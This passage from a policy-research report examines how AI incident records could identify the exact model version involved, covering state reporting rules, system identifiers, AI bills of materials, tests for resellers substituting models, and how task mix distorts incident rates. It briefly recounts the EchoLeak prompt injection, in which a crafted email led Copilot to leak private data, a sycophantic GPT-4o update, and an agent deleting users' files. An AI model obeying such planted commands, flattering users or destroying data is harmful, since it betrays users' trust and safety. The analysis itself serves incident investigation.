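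More reporters would also mean more duplicates and more work for small companies. A shop with one chatbot shouldn't have to do the root-cause analysis that the Code expects of an AI developer. It could file a short report and include the supplier's contact details. If a company fine-tuned the model, that company would be the best source of information about the new version, while the original developer could still describe the base model.

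### Confidential reports and public summaries

Companies have good reasons to want some reports kept private. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would help prevent the next incident but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A report might also reveal a weakness that attackers could still exploit. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because the prospect of a fine can deter the people who know most from reporting. According to act legal, the Commission has tried to reassure developers that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

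These arguments are strongest for details of how an incident happened and weaker for the version of a model already on sale, because its name is public. A company might still object to publishing that the version was linked to the harm, as Tesla did with its software versions. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but stress what outsiders can contribute. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, independent researchers and employees of rival companies raised questions that helped others understand the breach.

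An authority can still spot patterns in confidential reports, as NHTSA can with Tesla's crashes, but reports about one release might be split between the AI Office, California and New York. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. To match their reports, the states would need to identify each model in the same way.

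Outsiders will have to rely largely on yearly summaries. California's office must send these to the governor and legislators from January 2027, and New York's must do the same from January 2028. Each summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. Neither law requires a breakdown by model, and the offices could produce one only if developers had named the models or answered follow-up questions.

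Anonymity makes a breakdown by model difficult even with perfect reports. Suppose an office reviews nine incidents in a year, five involving Larch 4, three involving a rival's model and one involving a third model. Printing "Larch 4: 5" would identify the developer. Replacing the name with "Model A" might not hide it for long, because few companies train frontier models and New York will publish a list of registered large developers, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). If the press had already covered one of the five incidents, a reader might be able to identify Model A.

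The office could avoid this by combining the three models into one total of nine, but then nobody could see that Larch 4 accounted for more than half. It could instead group incidents by the model's year of release, provided each group included several developers. With only nine reports, even that might reveal too much. A lower reporting threshold that included near misses would give the office more incidents to group, making it easier to publish useful totals.

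For now, whether an incident was associated with internal use is the only fact about the model's circumstances that both states must collect in a fixed form. If OpenAI had had to report the Hugging Face breach, a summary could have counted it as one incident of internal use, and readers would not have learned that one of the two models was already publicly available.

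## Proposals for identifiers and links between datasets

A developer can satisfy California's and New York's reporting rules without naming a model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that each report give the details an investigator would need to find the cause of an incident, including the exact model and system versions and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Investigators could then group incidents that involve the same system and try to reproduce them.

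They also want developers to keep records that investigators can request. Activity logs would contain all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. Change logs would list what the developer altered in each new version, including the training data, human feedback, training method and surrounding software.

### Matching suspected causes to records

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors are developers' choices in building the system, such as how they trained the model. Contextual factors are specific to the case, such as a faulty tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are the agent's mistakes in handling information, such as overlooking a warning, though the term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. The table applies these groups to the hypothetical drain-cleaner poisoning.

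| Group | Suspected cause | What to check | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training on customers' ratings | Change log for Larch 4 Small | The bad advice began with a release that gave ratings more weight |
| System | Instruction to suggest items in stock | System prompt and its history | The advice stops when a tester removes the instruction |
| Context | Incomplete product page | Text that the catalogue search returned | The page left out a warning about mixing products |
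| Context | Missing information | Customer's messages | The customer asked about the second product in a new chat |
| Cognitive | Overlooked warning | Model's reasoning trace and answer | The warning was on the page but not in the answer |

To test the instruction about items in stock, the tester needs the model version that gave the advice, because a newer release might behave differently for other reasons. The test for an overlooked warning is less reliable because it relies on the reasoning trace, the text that some models write while working out an answer. Ezell and colleagues caution that this text doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

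They also apply the framework to EchoLeak, the 2025 weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email extract private data. They could tell from public information that Copilot's software had neither filtered out the email nor blocked the harmful answer, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for a user request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults might need different fixes. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the email, the prompts Copilot built from it and the model's reasoning trace, none of which was public.

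### Identifiers for running systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, which in most cases means one chat session. The first part of the ID would be the same for every session on a given system, and the second would be unique to the session. The ID would also link to the system's documentation, earlier incidents, and any instances that the session had started or that had started it.

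The system part of an identifier should change when the underlying model changes. Chan and colleagues treat ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 as different systems, and they would give a fine-tuned copy its own identifier with a link to the original. A router makes this harder because the model can change mid-session. Chan and colleagues mention that future identifiers might cover an instance only between two points in time, which a routed conversation would require.

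An ID is poor evidence if an attacker could have altered it in transit, invented it, or copied it from another system. Encryption and digital signatures can guard against this, but they don't ensure that the linked information is correct. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, so a genuine ID linked to that card would have led to outdated documentation.

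These identifiers were a proposal, and Chan and colleagues recommended only limited trials, starting where AI systems make payments or contact people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the access tokens agents already use to log in to online services could help investigators trace an incident. However, a token usually identifies a user or a device, not the model.

### Ingredient lists, package names and flaw reports

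A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that two widely adopted formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, did not fully cover datasets and models. An AI bill of materials also lists datasets and models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA called for including AI models and their data in such lists as early as 2023.

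In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a recommended list of 50 elements in seven groups. The group for models includes the name, version, date of the latest update, producer and training techniques. It also includes a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the producer gives no version, whoever compiles the list should record it as unknown. The guidance is voluntary. It has no separate element for the system prompt or for training compute, the amount of computation used to train the model.

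A bill of materials describes a system on a particular date, so it doesn't show what was running during an incident unless somebody kept it current. The supplier of Ask Penny could give the hardware chain a list that includes the 3 March release of Larch 4 Small. Because the supplier's software always requests the newest release, the list would be wrong as soon as the next release came out.

The G7 guidance recommends identifying models with codes that security teams already use for software. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is a standard format for a product's maker, name and version, and NIST maintains a dictionary of these names. A package URL (PURL) records a software package's source, name and usually its version. PURLs suit models that people download. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, somebody would have to create a new identifier for each release, including releases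 that the developer didn't announce.

Vulnerability records use separate identifiers for the flaw and the product. CVE-2025-32711 identifies the EchoLeak flaw, and its record links the flaw to Microsoft 365 Copilot. A security team can use the record to check whether it has the affected product, but the product's name doesn't show which language model Copilot was using.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for AI. Outside testers would describe flaws in a standard report, and shared infrastructure would pass the report to everyone the flaw might affect. Testers could report a flaw before it harmed anyone, so a tester who found in the first week of March that Larch 4 Small recommended dangerous mixtures could have reported it before the customer was poisoned. If the flaw report and the incident record both identified the model as the 3 March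 release, an investigator could connect them even though the tester had never heard of Ask Penny.

### A record that the provider can complete

These proposals identify sessions, components and flaws. An incident record also has to show which of them were involved in one event and how anyone knows. The OECD's form has a single optional box for the system's name and version. The layout below instead has seven fields, two of which describe the quality of the evidence:

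- **Event time:** when the AI gave the answer or took the action, which may be long before the harm
- **Product:** the name the user saw
- **Model version:** the dated release, or "unknown"
- **Route:** how the request reached the model, including any router, reseller or local copy
- **Instructions and tools:** the versions of the system prompt and tools in use
- **Source:** who identified the model, and from what
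- **Confidence:** high for a log of the request, medium for a model label or a match with release dates, and low for memory or inference

Suppose someone followed harmful advice that ChatGPT gave on 26 April 2025. OpenAI had finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o the day before. The user knows the date, the product and the conversation ID, a code that identifies one chat. The provider, the company that runs the model, can add the model's identity and version.

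| Field | User's entry | After the provider's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | 26 April 2025, evening | 26 April 2025, 20:14 |
| Product | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Model version | Unknown | GPT-4o, release of 24–25 April 2025 |
| Route | Phone app | Phone app to OpenAI's servers |
| Instructions and tools | Unknown | System prompt from before Sunday's change; memory on |
| Source | User, with conversation ID | Provider's log |
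| Confidence | Low | High |

The user would send the form to an incident database, which would forward the conversation ID and the approximate time to OpenAI. OpenAI would ask the account holder to approve the request, since anyone who had seen the ID could otherwise use it. It would then find the harmful answer in its logs, using the time because one conversation can include answers from several model versions, and return the missing entries.

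According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI can already find the activity logs for a reported problem if the user includes the conversation ID. The results stay inside the company, so a public database still needs a way to get them.

The provider may have deleted the logs by the time anyone asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Michael Lines's lawsuit came fifteen months after his overdose, and many logs would not last that long. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that the developer extends when an incident needs investigation, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

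A provider could keep the version details for longer than the conversation. The time, model version and prompt version take up very little space and reveal much less than a chat about someone's health. The provider could also put a signed version label in the user's copy of the conversation, so the user would still have evidence of the version even if the provider deleted all its records.

Without a log, an editor could still compare the date with OpenAI's account of the update. This would identify the version with medium confidence for 26 April, but not for 24 April, because the release was still under way then.

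The exact time also creates a privacy risk. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of an AI system's activities could help someone identify its user. Publishing only the month would protect people better, but in April 2025 the month would not distinguish the sycophantic version from the ones before and after it. The database could keep the exact time private until the provider has supplied the version, and then publish the version with only the month.

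A long form may discourage people from reporting. Agarwal and Nene's 30-field schema includes four fields about the submitter and the sources. In the ChatGPT example, the user supplies a date, a product name, the app they used and a code they can copy from the screen. A small company such as the hardware chain could supply similar details if its supplier's software saved a request number with each answer.

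### Joining records to a model registry

A model registry has one entry per model version. An analyst can join it to the incident records by matching the version in each incident to the same version in the registry. As with medical devices, the incident record then doesn't need to describe the training itself. This only works if the version is written the same way in both datasets.

The registry's entry for the version in the ChatGPT example would look like this:

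| Registry field | GPT-4o, release of 24–25 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Release | 24–25 April 2025; rollback began on 28 April |
| Training compute | Not published |
| Training method | Reinforcement learning, with an added signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| Other changes | Better use of memory, and fresher data |

After the join, an analyst could find all recorded incidents involving this release and compare them with incidents from the version OpenAI restored. They could also search the registry for other models whose developers had used ratings from ordinary users, and check whether incidents involving excessive agreement were more common with those models.

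OpenAI published these training details only because the update went wrong. For most versions of a commercial model, the entry for training method would be blank or too general to be useful, since many developers use some form of reinforcement learning. Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators see the details on request. A public registry could collect less detail, such as whether the developer trained the version on users' ratings, recorded as "yes", "no" or "undisclosed".

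The training compute would not have explained this incident even if OpenAI had published it. The April release updated an existing model, which normally takes far less compute than the original training. The registry would therefore show nearly the same total for the sycophantic version and the one before it.

### What public registries contain

Hugging Face is the largest public source of model entries. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found nearly three million public models there. They selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and used a free tool to generate a bill of materials from each model's page.

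| Information | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 97,940 | 100% |
| Licence | 71,640 | 73% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39% |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as those used in training) | 24,884 | 25% |

The identifiers are much more complete than the information about training. An analyst could match an incident to most of these models but would often learn little from the match. Some completed fields also lack useful information. Almost every bill of materials had a description, but only 211 descriptions had real content instead of placeholder text. Erfan and colleagues did not check the versions in the same way, so the 100% for versions counts every field with an entry, whether or not the entry was correct.

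Government AI registers mostly list systems instead of models. Agarwal and Nene mention registers of public-sector AI in Amsterdam, Helsinki and Chile. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes linking such registers to incident reports so that investigators could follow a system throughout its life. Register entries typically give the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, techniques and responsible parties. These details could help explain why a city used a chatbot, but the city would also have to record each model version behind the chatbot to identify the model involved in an incident.

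Epoch AI, the best-known public source for training compute, publishes dates and compute estimates for many notable models. An analyst would probably have to combine several registries, and each may use a different name for the same model.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider to ask and no conversation ID, but they do have the model file. Their software could calculate the file's hash and add it to the incident record, and a registry that listed the same hash would identify the exact file. The method fails if someone has fine-tuned or compressed the model, because any change to the file produces a new hash. The G7 guidance therefore asks for a model's lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. An analyst could then trace an altered copy to its original, if whoever altered it had recorded the lineage.

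### When a service runs a different model

If a service names the wrong model, the incident is linked to the wrong registry entry. Suppose Ask Penny's supplier buys access to Larch 4 Small through a reseller. The supplier's logs show which model its software requested, but the reseller could have sent the request to a cheaper model. The layout therefore records the route as well as the version.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested for such substitutions by sending the same prompts to commercial services and to the original models, then measuring whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance. They tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. A provider might have caused a mismatch without swapping the model, by compressing it to save money, adding a hidden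 watermark to its answers or making a mistake with the settings.

The evidence for swapping is stronger among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three resellers that claimed to offer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It used fingerprinting, which sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations of reseller and model failed this test. Two of the resellers' versions of GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4, a much smaller open model.

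Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on systems whose models they knew, and it wrongly flagged 3% of those running the model they claimed to run. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 would be expected to fail by mistake, so error alone is unlikely to explain the eleven failures. The researchers chose popular resellers and do not extend the result to the other 14 they had identified.

A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but its accuracy there on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the amount of reasoning the model could do.

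Newer tests are cheap enough to run routinely. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a service to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. A test of 250 requests cost less than five US cents on each of the four models for which they calculated the cost. Among 16 models, it detected most cases in which one model had completely replaced another. For some models, however, even a small change to the instructions or settings caused a failure. A failed test therefore shows that the service behaves differently from the developer's own, but does not identify the cause.

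Substitution is harder to detect when a service sends only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this case. The test adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as a changed temperature, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely to have come from the advertised model. The researchers tried 16 combinations of models and settings in which a substitute answered 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of the combinations. Two older methods detected no substitution in the settings where the researchers compared them.

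The test did worst in a combination where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. It never detected this substitute at a 10% rate, even with 400 requests. This result is the most relevant to incident records because an investigator may need to tell two releases of one model apart, which can be hard to do from their answers. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-4o.

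Compression also makes models harder to identify. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that whether a compressed copy can be detected depends on the model and the question. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an earlier study that found output-based checks unreliable for detecting compressed models and partial substitution. The paper also mentions Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks how other companies run one family of open models.

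None of these tests can prove which model wrote a particular answer months ago. Suppose a test shows that Ask Penny's reseller sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model and the other 90% to Larch 4 Small. The chance that each model wrote the dangerous advice depends on both its share of requests and how often it gives such advice. If the cheaper model gives such advice five times as often, the chance that it wrote the answer is 0.1 × 5 / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1), or about 36%. The incident record should then list both models, with low confidence in either.

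A provider could offer better evidence by proving that it ran the model it advertised. Cryptographic proofs can do this, but they used to be far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that needed 41 minutes to prove one answer from a small image-recognition model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks only a small fraction of requests, which slowed the service by less than 1% in experiments. Regular checks like these would make a reseller's logs more credible, although the answer that caused the harm would probably not be among those checked.

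## Whether the missing fields hide trends linked to capability

A model version can help reveal a trend only if someone close to the incident knows it, the incident form has a field for it, and someone fills in that field and publishes it. An analyst must then match the version with usage figures for it. The table compares ten record systems and cases on these points.

| Record or case | Does the reporter know the model? | Does anyone ask for it? | Filled in? | Published? | Matched with use? |
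|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Journalists sometimes do | No separate field | Model in 9 of 12 example records, dated version in none | Yes | No |
| OECD's common form | Developers usually, users seldom | Optional, for the product's name and version | No figures | Each authority decides | Four broad levels of use |
| NHTSA crash reports | Manufacturers usually | Required | Yes, or marked unknown | Withheld for Tesla | No mileage by version |
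| FDA device reports | Hospitals can read the software's version on screen | Yes, within the device identifier | Often missing or wrong | Not always | No |
| Charlotin's court rulings | Filers often know the tool, seldom the version | Courts rarely ask | Tool in 20% of entries for US lawyers | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | OpenAI did | No | Yes | Yes, by choice | Total weekly users only |
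| Agent Incident Registry | Vendors usually | No field | No | No | No |
| Posts on X about scheming | Some users | Yes, every model mentioned | No figures | No counts by model | Compared with posts, not use |
| EU reports under Article 55 | Developers | Required | Not public | No duty to publish | Not a required item |
| California and New York reports | Developers | Not required | Developer's choice | Yearly anonymised totals only | Not a required item |

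None of the ten cases has a figure for how much people used each version. The GPT-4o update comes closest because OpenAI published its dates, but OpenAI's weekly user figure counts people, not conversations.

The missing facts fall into three groups, which need different remedies. Some facts were never recorded. If Ask Penny's supplier saved no log of which release answered the question about the drain, no later inquiry can recover that information. Other facts exist, but the people who have them keep them private, as with Tesla's software versions and the names of the tools that lawyers used. The rest are in separate datasets that nobody has joined. For example, NHTSA has the software version for many crashes, and the manufacturers know how far their cars drive.

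Joining datasets is often the easiest remedy because it requires no new data collection. Disclosure requires a rule or a court order. Recording is the most urgent because it has to happen at the time of the incident.

### A constant rate that hides a difference

Suppose people use an AI model, Larch 4, 100 million times in one year, and a database records 100 incidents. The next January, Larch 4's developer releases a more capable model, Larch 5. Total use and the number of incidents both stay the same.

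| | Uses | Incidents | Incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, Larch 4 | 100 million | 100 | 1 |
| Year two, Larch 4 | 60 million | 30 | 0.5 |
| Year two, Larch 5 | 40 million | 70 | 1.75 |
| Year two, both models | 100 million | 100 | 1 |

An analyst whose records name only the developer would find no change between the first row and the last. If the records also named the model, and usage figures were available for each model, the analyst would find that Larch 5's rate was 3.5 times Larch 4's.

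A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 and 70 incidents, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.3 to 5.4. If the database had caught only a tenth of those incidents, 3 and 7, the ratio would still be 3.5, but the interval would run from 0.9 to 13.5. That range includes 1, so the two models might be equally safe. A model field therefore helps most with common kinds of incident. For rare and severe ones, an analyst may know the model version in every report and still have too few cases to compare models.

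In the middle rows, though, Larch 4's own rate fell by half between the two years. If Larch 4 is a single fixed version, its weights stayed the same, so something else must have changed.

### What people give each model to do

In this example, the change came from which tasks people gave each model. Each model causes 0.25 incidents per million easy uses and 2.75 per million hard ones. When Larch 5 came out, people moved most of their hard tasks to it. Hard tasks fell from 30% to 10% of Larch 4's use and made up 60% of Larch 5's.

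| | Easy uses | Incidents expected | Hard uses | Incidents expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, Larch 4 | 70 million | 17.5 | 30 million | 82.5 | 100 |
| Year two, Larch 4 | 54 million | 13.5 | 6 million | 16.5 | 30 |
| Year two, Larch 5 | 16 million | 4 | 24 million | 66 | 70 |

People gave the two models 30 million hard tasks in year two, the same number they gave Larch 4 alone in year one, so the overall rate stayed at 1 per million. The two models were equally dangerous at the same kind of task. The analyst needed a model field to find the gap between them and task data to avoid misreading it. Similarly, the apparent trend with agents' autonomy mostly reflected how people had found out about the events.

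A safer model can even look worse. If Larch 5 caused 20% fewer incidents than Larch 4 on both kinds of task, its rates would be 0.2 and 2.2 per million uses. It would then have 56 incidents in 40 million uses, or 1.4 per million, which is still 2.8 times Larch 4's rate. A company that read only the rates by model might withdraw Larch 5 and send the hard tasks back to Larch 4, which causes more incidents on them.

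Splitting by task can also hide a rise in incidents that results from greater capability. Suppose that in year three people give Larch 5 another 20 million hard tasks, which they used to do themselves because no model was good enough. At the original rates, that adds 55 incidents, and the overall rate rises from 1 to about 1.3 per million. Neither model's rate has changed for either kind of task, but the overall rate has risen because of greater capability, since people would not have used a weaker model for these tasks. An analyst who wants to know whether a model makes more harmful mistakes at a given task should split by task, but one who wants to know the total effect of releasing it should also count the extra tasks. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis would subtract any harm that AI avoided by replacing another cause of harm, such as the mistakes people made when they did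 these tasks themselves.

Even a difference that remains after the split may come from something other than capability, such as a lower price that attracts less careful customers. An analyst couldn't separate these explanations by comparing only two models, and would need many versions, with a capability score for each, to check whether incident rates rose or fell with the scores.

### Usage figures by model and task

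Atherton and McGregor, the editors of the AI Incident Database, also tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible exposure figure as the denominator. Several companies publish some of the usage data needed for such a figure.

Anthropic's figures show that people do match models to tasks. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed a sample of Claude conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. Among paying users of the Claude website and app, Opus, then the company's most capable class of model, handled 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Companies and programmers who reach Claude through their own software were more selective. Opus's share of their tasks rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that American workers earn for a type of task, compared with 1.5 points on the website and app.

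These differences are much smaller than in the Larch example. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on the website and app. If the share was the same among paying users, such tasks accounted for about 38% of Opus's use and 32% of the other models' use. Such a small difference could explain only a small gap in incident rates. But occupation is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is, and wages are even less reliable as a guide to how dangerous it is. Advice about drain cleaner, for example, has little value in the labour market but can put someone in hospital.

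An earlier report came closer to measuring difficulty directly. Anthropic had Claude answer the same questions about every sampled conversation, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy the AI had and whether it succeeded. An analyst could use these ratings to separate easy uses from hard ones. But the sample, from November 2025, came mostly from Sonnet 4.5, so it offers little basis for comparing models.

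The product can matter as much as the task. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that Opus served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, but only 10% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products. People also gave Claude more freedom in Claude Code. For blog posts and articles, the median Claude Code session had one human prompt, while the median conversation in the other products had 13 rounds, each giving the person a chance to catch a mistake. Claude Code sessions also scored an average of 0.37 points higher on a five-point autonomy scale. The gap was still 0.26 points among Sonnet-class sessions, so most of it did not come from the choice of model. If Opus deleted more files than Sonnet, that might be partly because it does more of its work in Claude Code. An analyst would therefore have to split the incidents by product as well.

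Anthropic's figures have two further limits as a measure of exposure. They are shares, but calculating an incident rate requires counts. They also group models by class. The February sample coincided with the release of Opus 4.6, three months after Opus 4.5, so "Opus" in that sample may cover both versions.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, covers far more developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is a study of OpenRouter's records of billions of requests. Each record gives the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and whether the request used tools. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025, so the data also cover models whose developers often can't see how people use them.

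The task labels cover much less. OpenRouter has labeled prompts only since May 2025, and it labels about 0.25% of them, all from users who opted in for a discount. Its software reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and assigns it a broad subject, such as programming or roleplay. A one-line correction and the deletion of a production database could both count as programming. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from the people in incident records, most of whom used a company's own app.

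Tokens are also an awkward measure of exposure. Anthropic found that conversations for building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. Measured in tokens, one app counts for as much use as roughly fifteen explanations. Counting tokens might suit harms that become more likely the longer an agent works, but it would make bad medical advice look rare in a model that people mostly use for programming.

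OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) samples ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, subscription plan, region and age, but not by model. It suggests that a user's plan partly indicates which models they use for work. The plan may have become a better indicator in October 2026, when free and paid plans began using different default models for ordinary chats. But the data exclude business accounts and Codex, so they provide no denominator for the two cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's files or database.

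Robotaxis and other automated vehicles have better exposure data than chatbots, because miles are easier to define than uses. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, based on an industry association's totals and milestones that Waymo announced. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Part of the fall may be because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025. The estimate also pools every company and software release, so a dangerous release could be hidden in it, as Larch 5 was.

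Yearly figures also hide short episodes. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise that reverses within the period. If the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had tripled the rate of some harm for the four days it was fully released, and use had stayed steady, the yearly rate would have risen by about 2%. An analyst could find the episode only with usage data dated as precisely as the releases.

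Developers could supply most of what is missing without publishing any conversations. A monthly count of uses for each version, split by product and by a few dozen kinds of task, would provide the denominator for that version's incident rate. Developers might object that the counts would show competitors which products were growing, but they could reduce that risk by delaying publication or rounding the numbers.

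### Organisations, settings and blame

Some would object that sorting incidents by model misplaces the blame. The hardware chain told Ask Penny to recommend items in stock and ran it without a safety filter. If the database lists the poisoning under Larch 4, readers may blame the developer and overlook the chain's decisions, even though a better model might not have corrected them.

Research on incidents partly supports this objection. Li and colleagues labelled the causes of failure in 499 incidents, some of which had several. They applied labels for how people used the system 301 times, compared with 118 for its development and testing, 112 for its design and 9 for its release. Malicious use accounted for 198 of the 301, and much of it involved deepfakes. In many of these cases the model did what its user wanted. Richards and colleagues cite Macrae's study of a fatal self-driving crash,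 which also found organisational and cultural sources of risk.

But an incident record can include both system and human causes. Li and colleagues gave two labels to invented citations in court, one for the system's hallucination and one for the lawyer's failure to check it, because the harm required both. The AI Incident Database's separate fields already allow this. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a system can be implicated without being solely responsible, and that responsibility may be spread among developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users.

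An analyst who suspects that an organisation caused a group of incidents also needs to know which model version it used. Suppose ten shops with similar numbers of customers use the same release of Larch 4. If eight of nine poisonings happen at one shop, the cause is probably something that shop did. If the poisonings are spread evenly across the shops, the release is a more likely cause. Without the version, the analyst couldn't tell whether the shop with eight cases was careless or had a worse model than the others.

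An incident caused by a person can still be linked to a model's capability. A swindler who clones a voice is to blame for the fraud, but a better model makes the voice more convincing and the fraud more likely to succeed. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make fake nude images, they found that it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. An incident report that included only the person who made the image, or only the app's name, would not show that many apps depended on the same model.

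The objection still applies to how people are likely to use the data, because a list of models ranked by incidents is easier to quote than a description of ten shops' safety procedures. Publishers of counts by model could reduce this problem by showing the deployers and causes beside the counts.

### Controlled tests

Controlled tests can measure the effects of capability more directly than incident records. A tester can give Larch 4 and Larch 5 the same thousand hard tasks, with the same instructions and settings, and count each model's errors. The tester also knows which model made each error, without waiting for a journalist or a court to name it. Liu and colleagues did this with legal citations and found differences between eight ChatGPT models that could not be seen in the table of court rulings.

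This method is better for finding out whether a more capable model makes fewer mistakes at a given task, but a mistake only becomes an incident if somebody misses it and acts on it. Suppose Larch 4 makes 100 mistakes and users catch 80 of them, leaving 20. If Larch 5 makes 50 mistakes, but users trust it more and catch only 20 of them, 30 are left. A test of the models alone would show an improvement, even though the people who rely on them would suffer more harm. The citation experiment suggests this could happen, because the newer models' more obscure citations take longer to check.

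Rare harms are also hard to test for. At 2.75 incidents per million hard uses, a tester would need more than a million realistic trials to expect three incidents. Testers therefore measure something more common that leads to harm, such as bad advice, and they need to know in advance what to look for. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests looked good.

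Test results are more useful when combined with an estimate of how often the tested situation occurs. Mengesha and colleagues used this method to estimate that chatbots' total failures in conversations about self-harm rose while failures per conversation fell. The AI Incident Database had only two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025, far too few to compare models. So they applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to the number of Americans using chatbots. They multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the failure rates OpenAI had measured for successive models, which gave about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

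Those totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured its failure rates on especially challenging conversations. The direction of the trend is more reliable, but it depends on other companies' chatbots having improved as ChatGPT did, during a period when OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60%. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that failures per conversation fell as use grew, a 10% probability that they rose, and a 32% probability of no clear classification.

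Investigators could use better incident records to check such estimates. If tests predicted that a new version would halve harmful advice, but incidents per use did not fall, investigators could look at how people were using it or at what the tests had left out. They could also repeat the conversation from an incident on the version that was running and on the one before it. For Ask Penny, they could ask both releases of Larch 4 Small how to clear a blocked drain, with the same instructions and product catalogue, often enough to see whether the dangerous advice began on 3 March.
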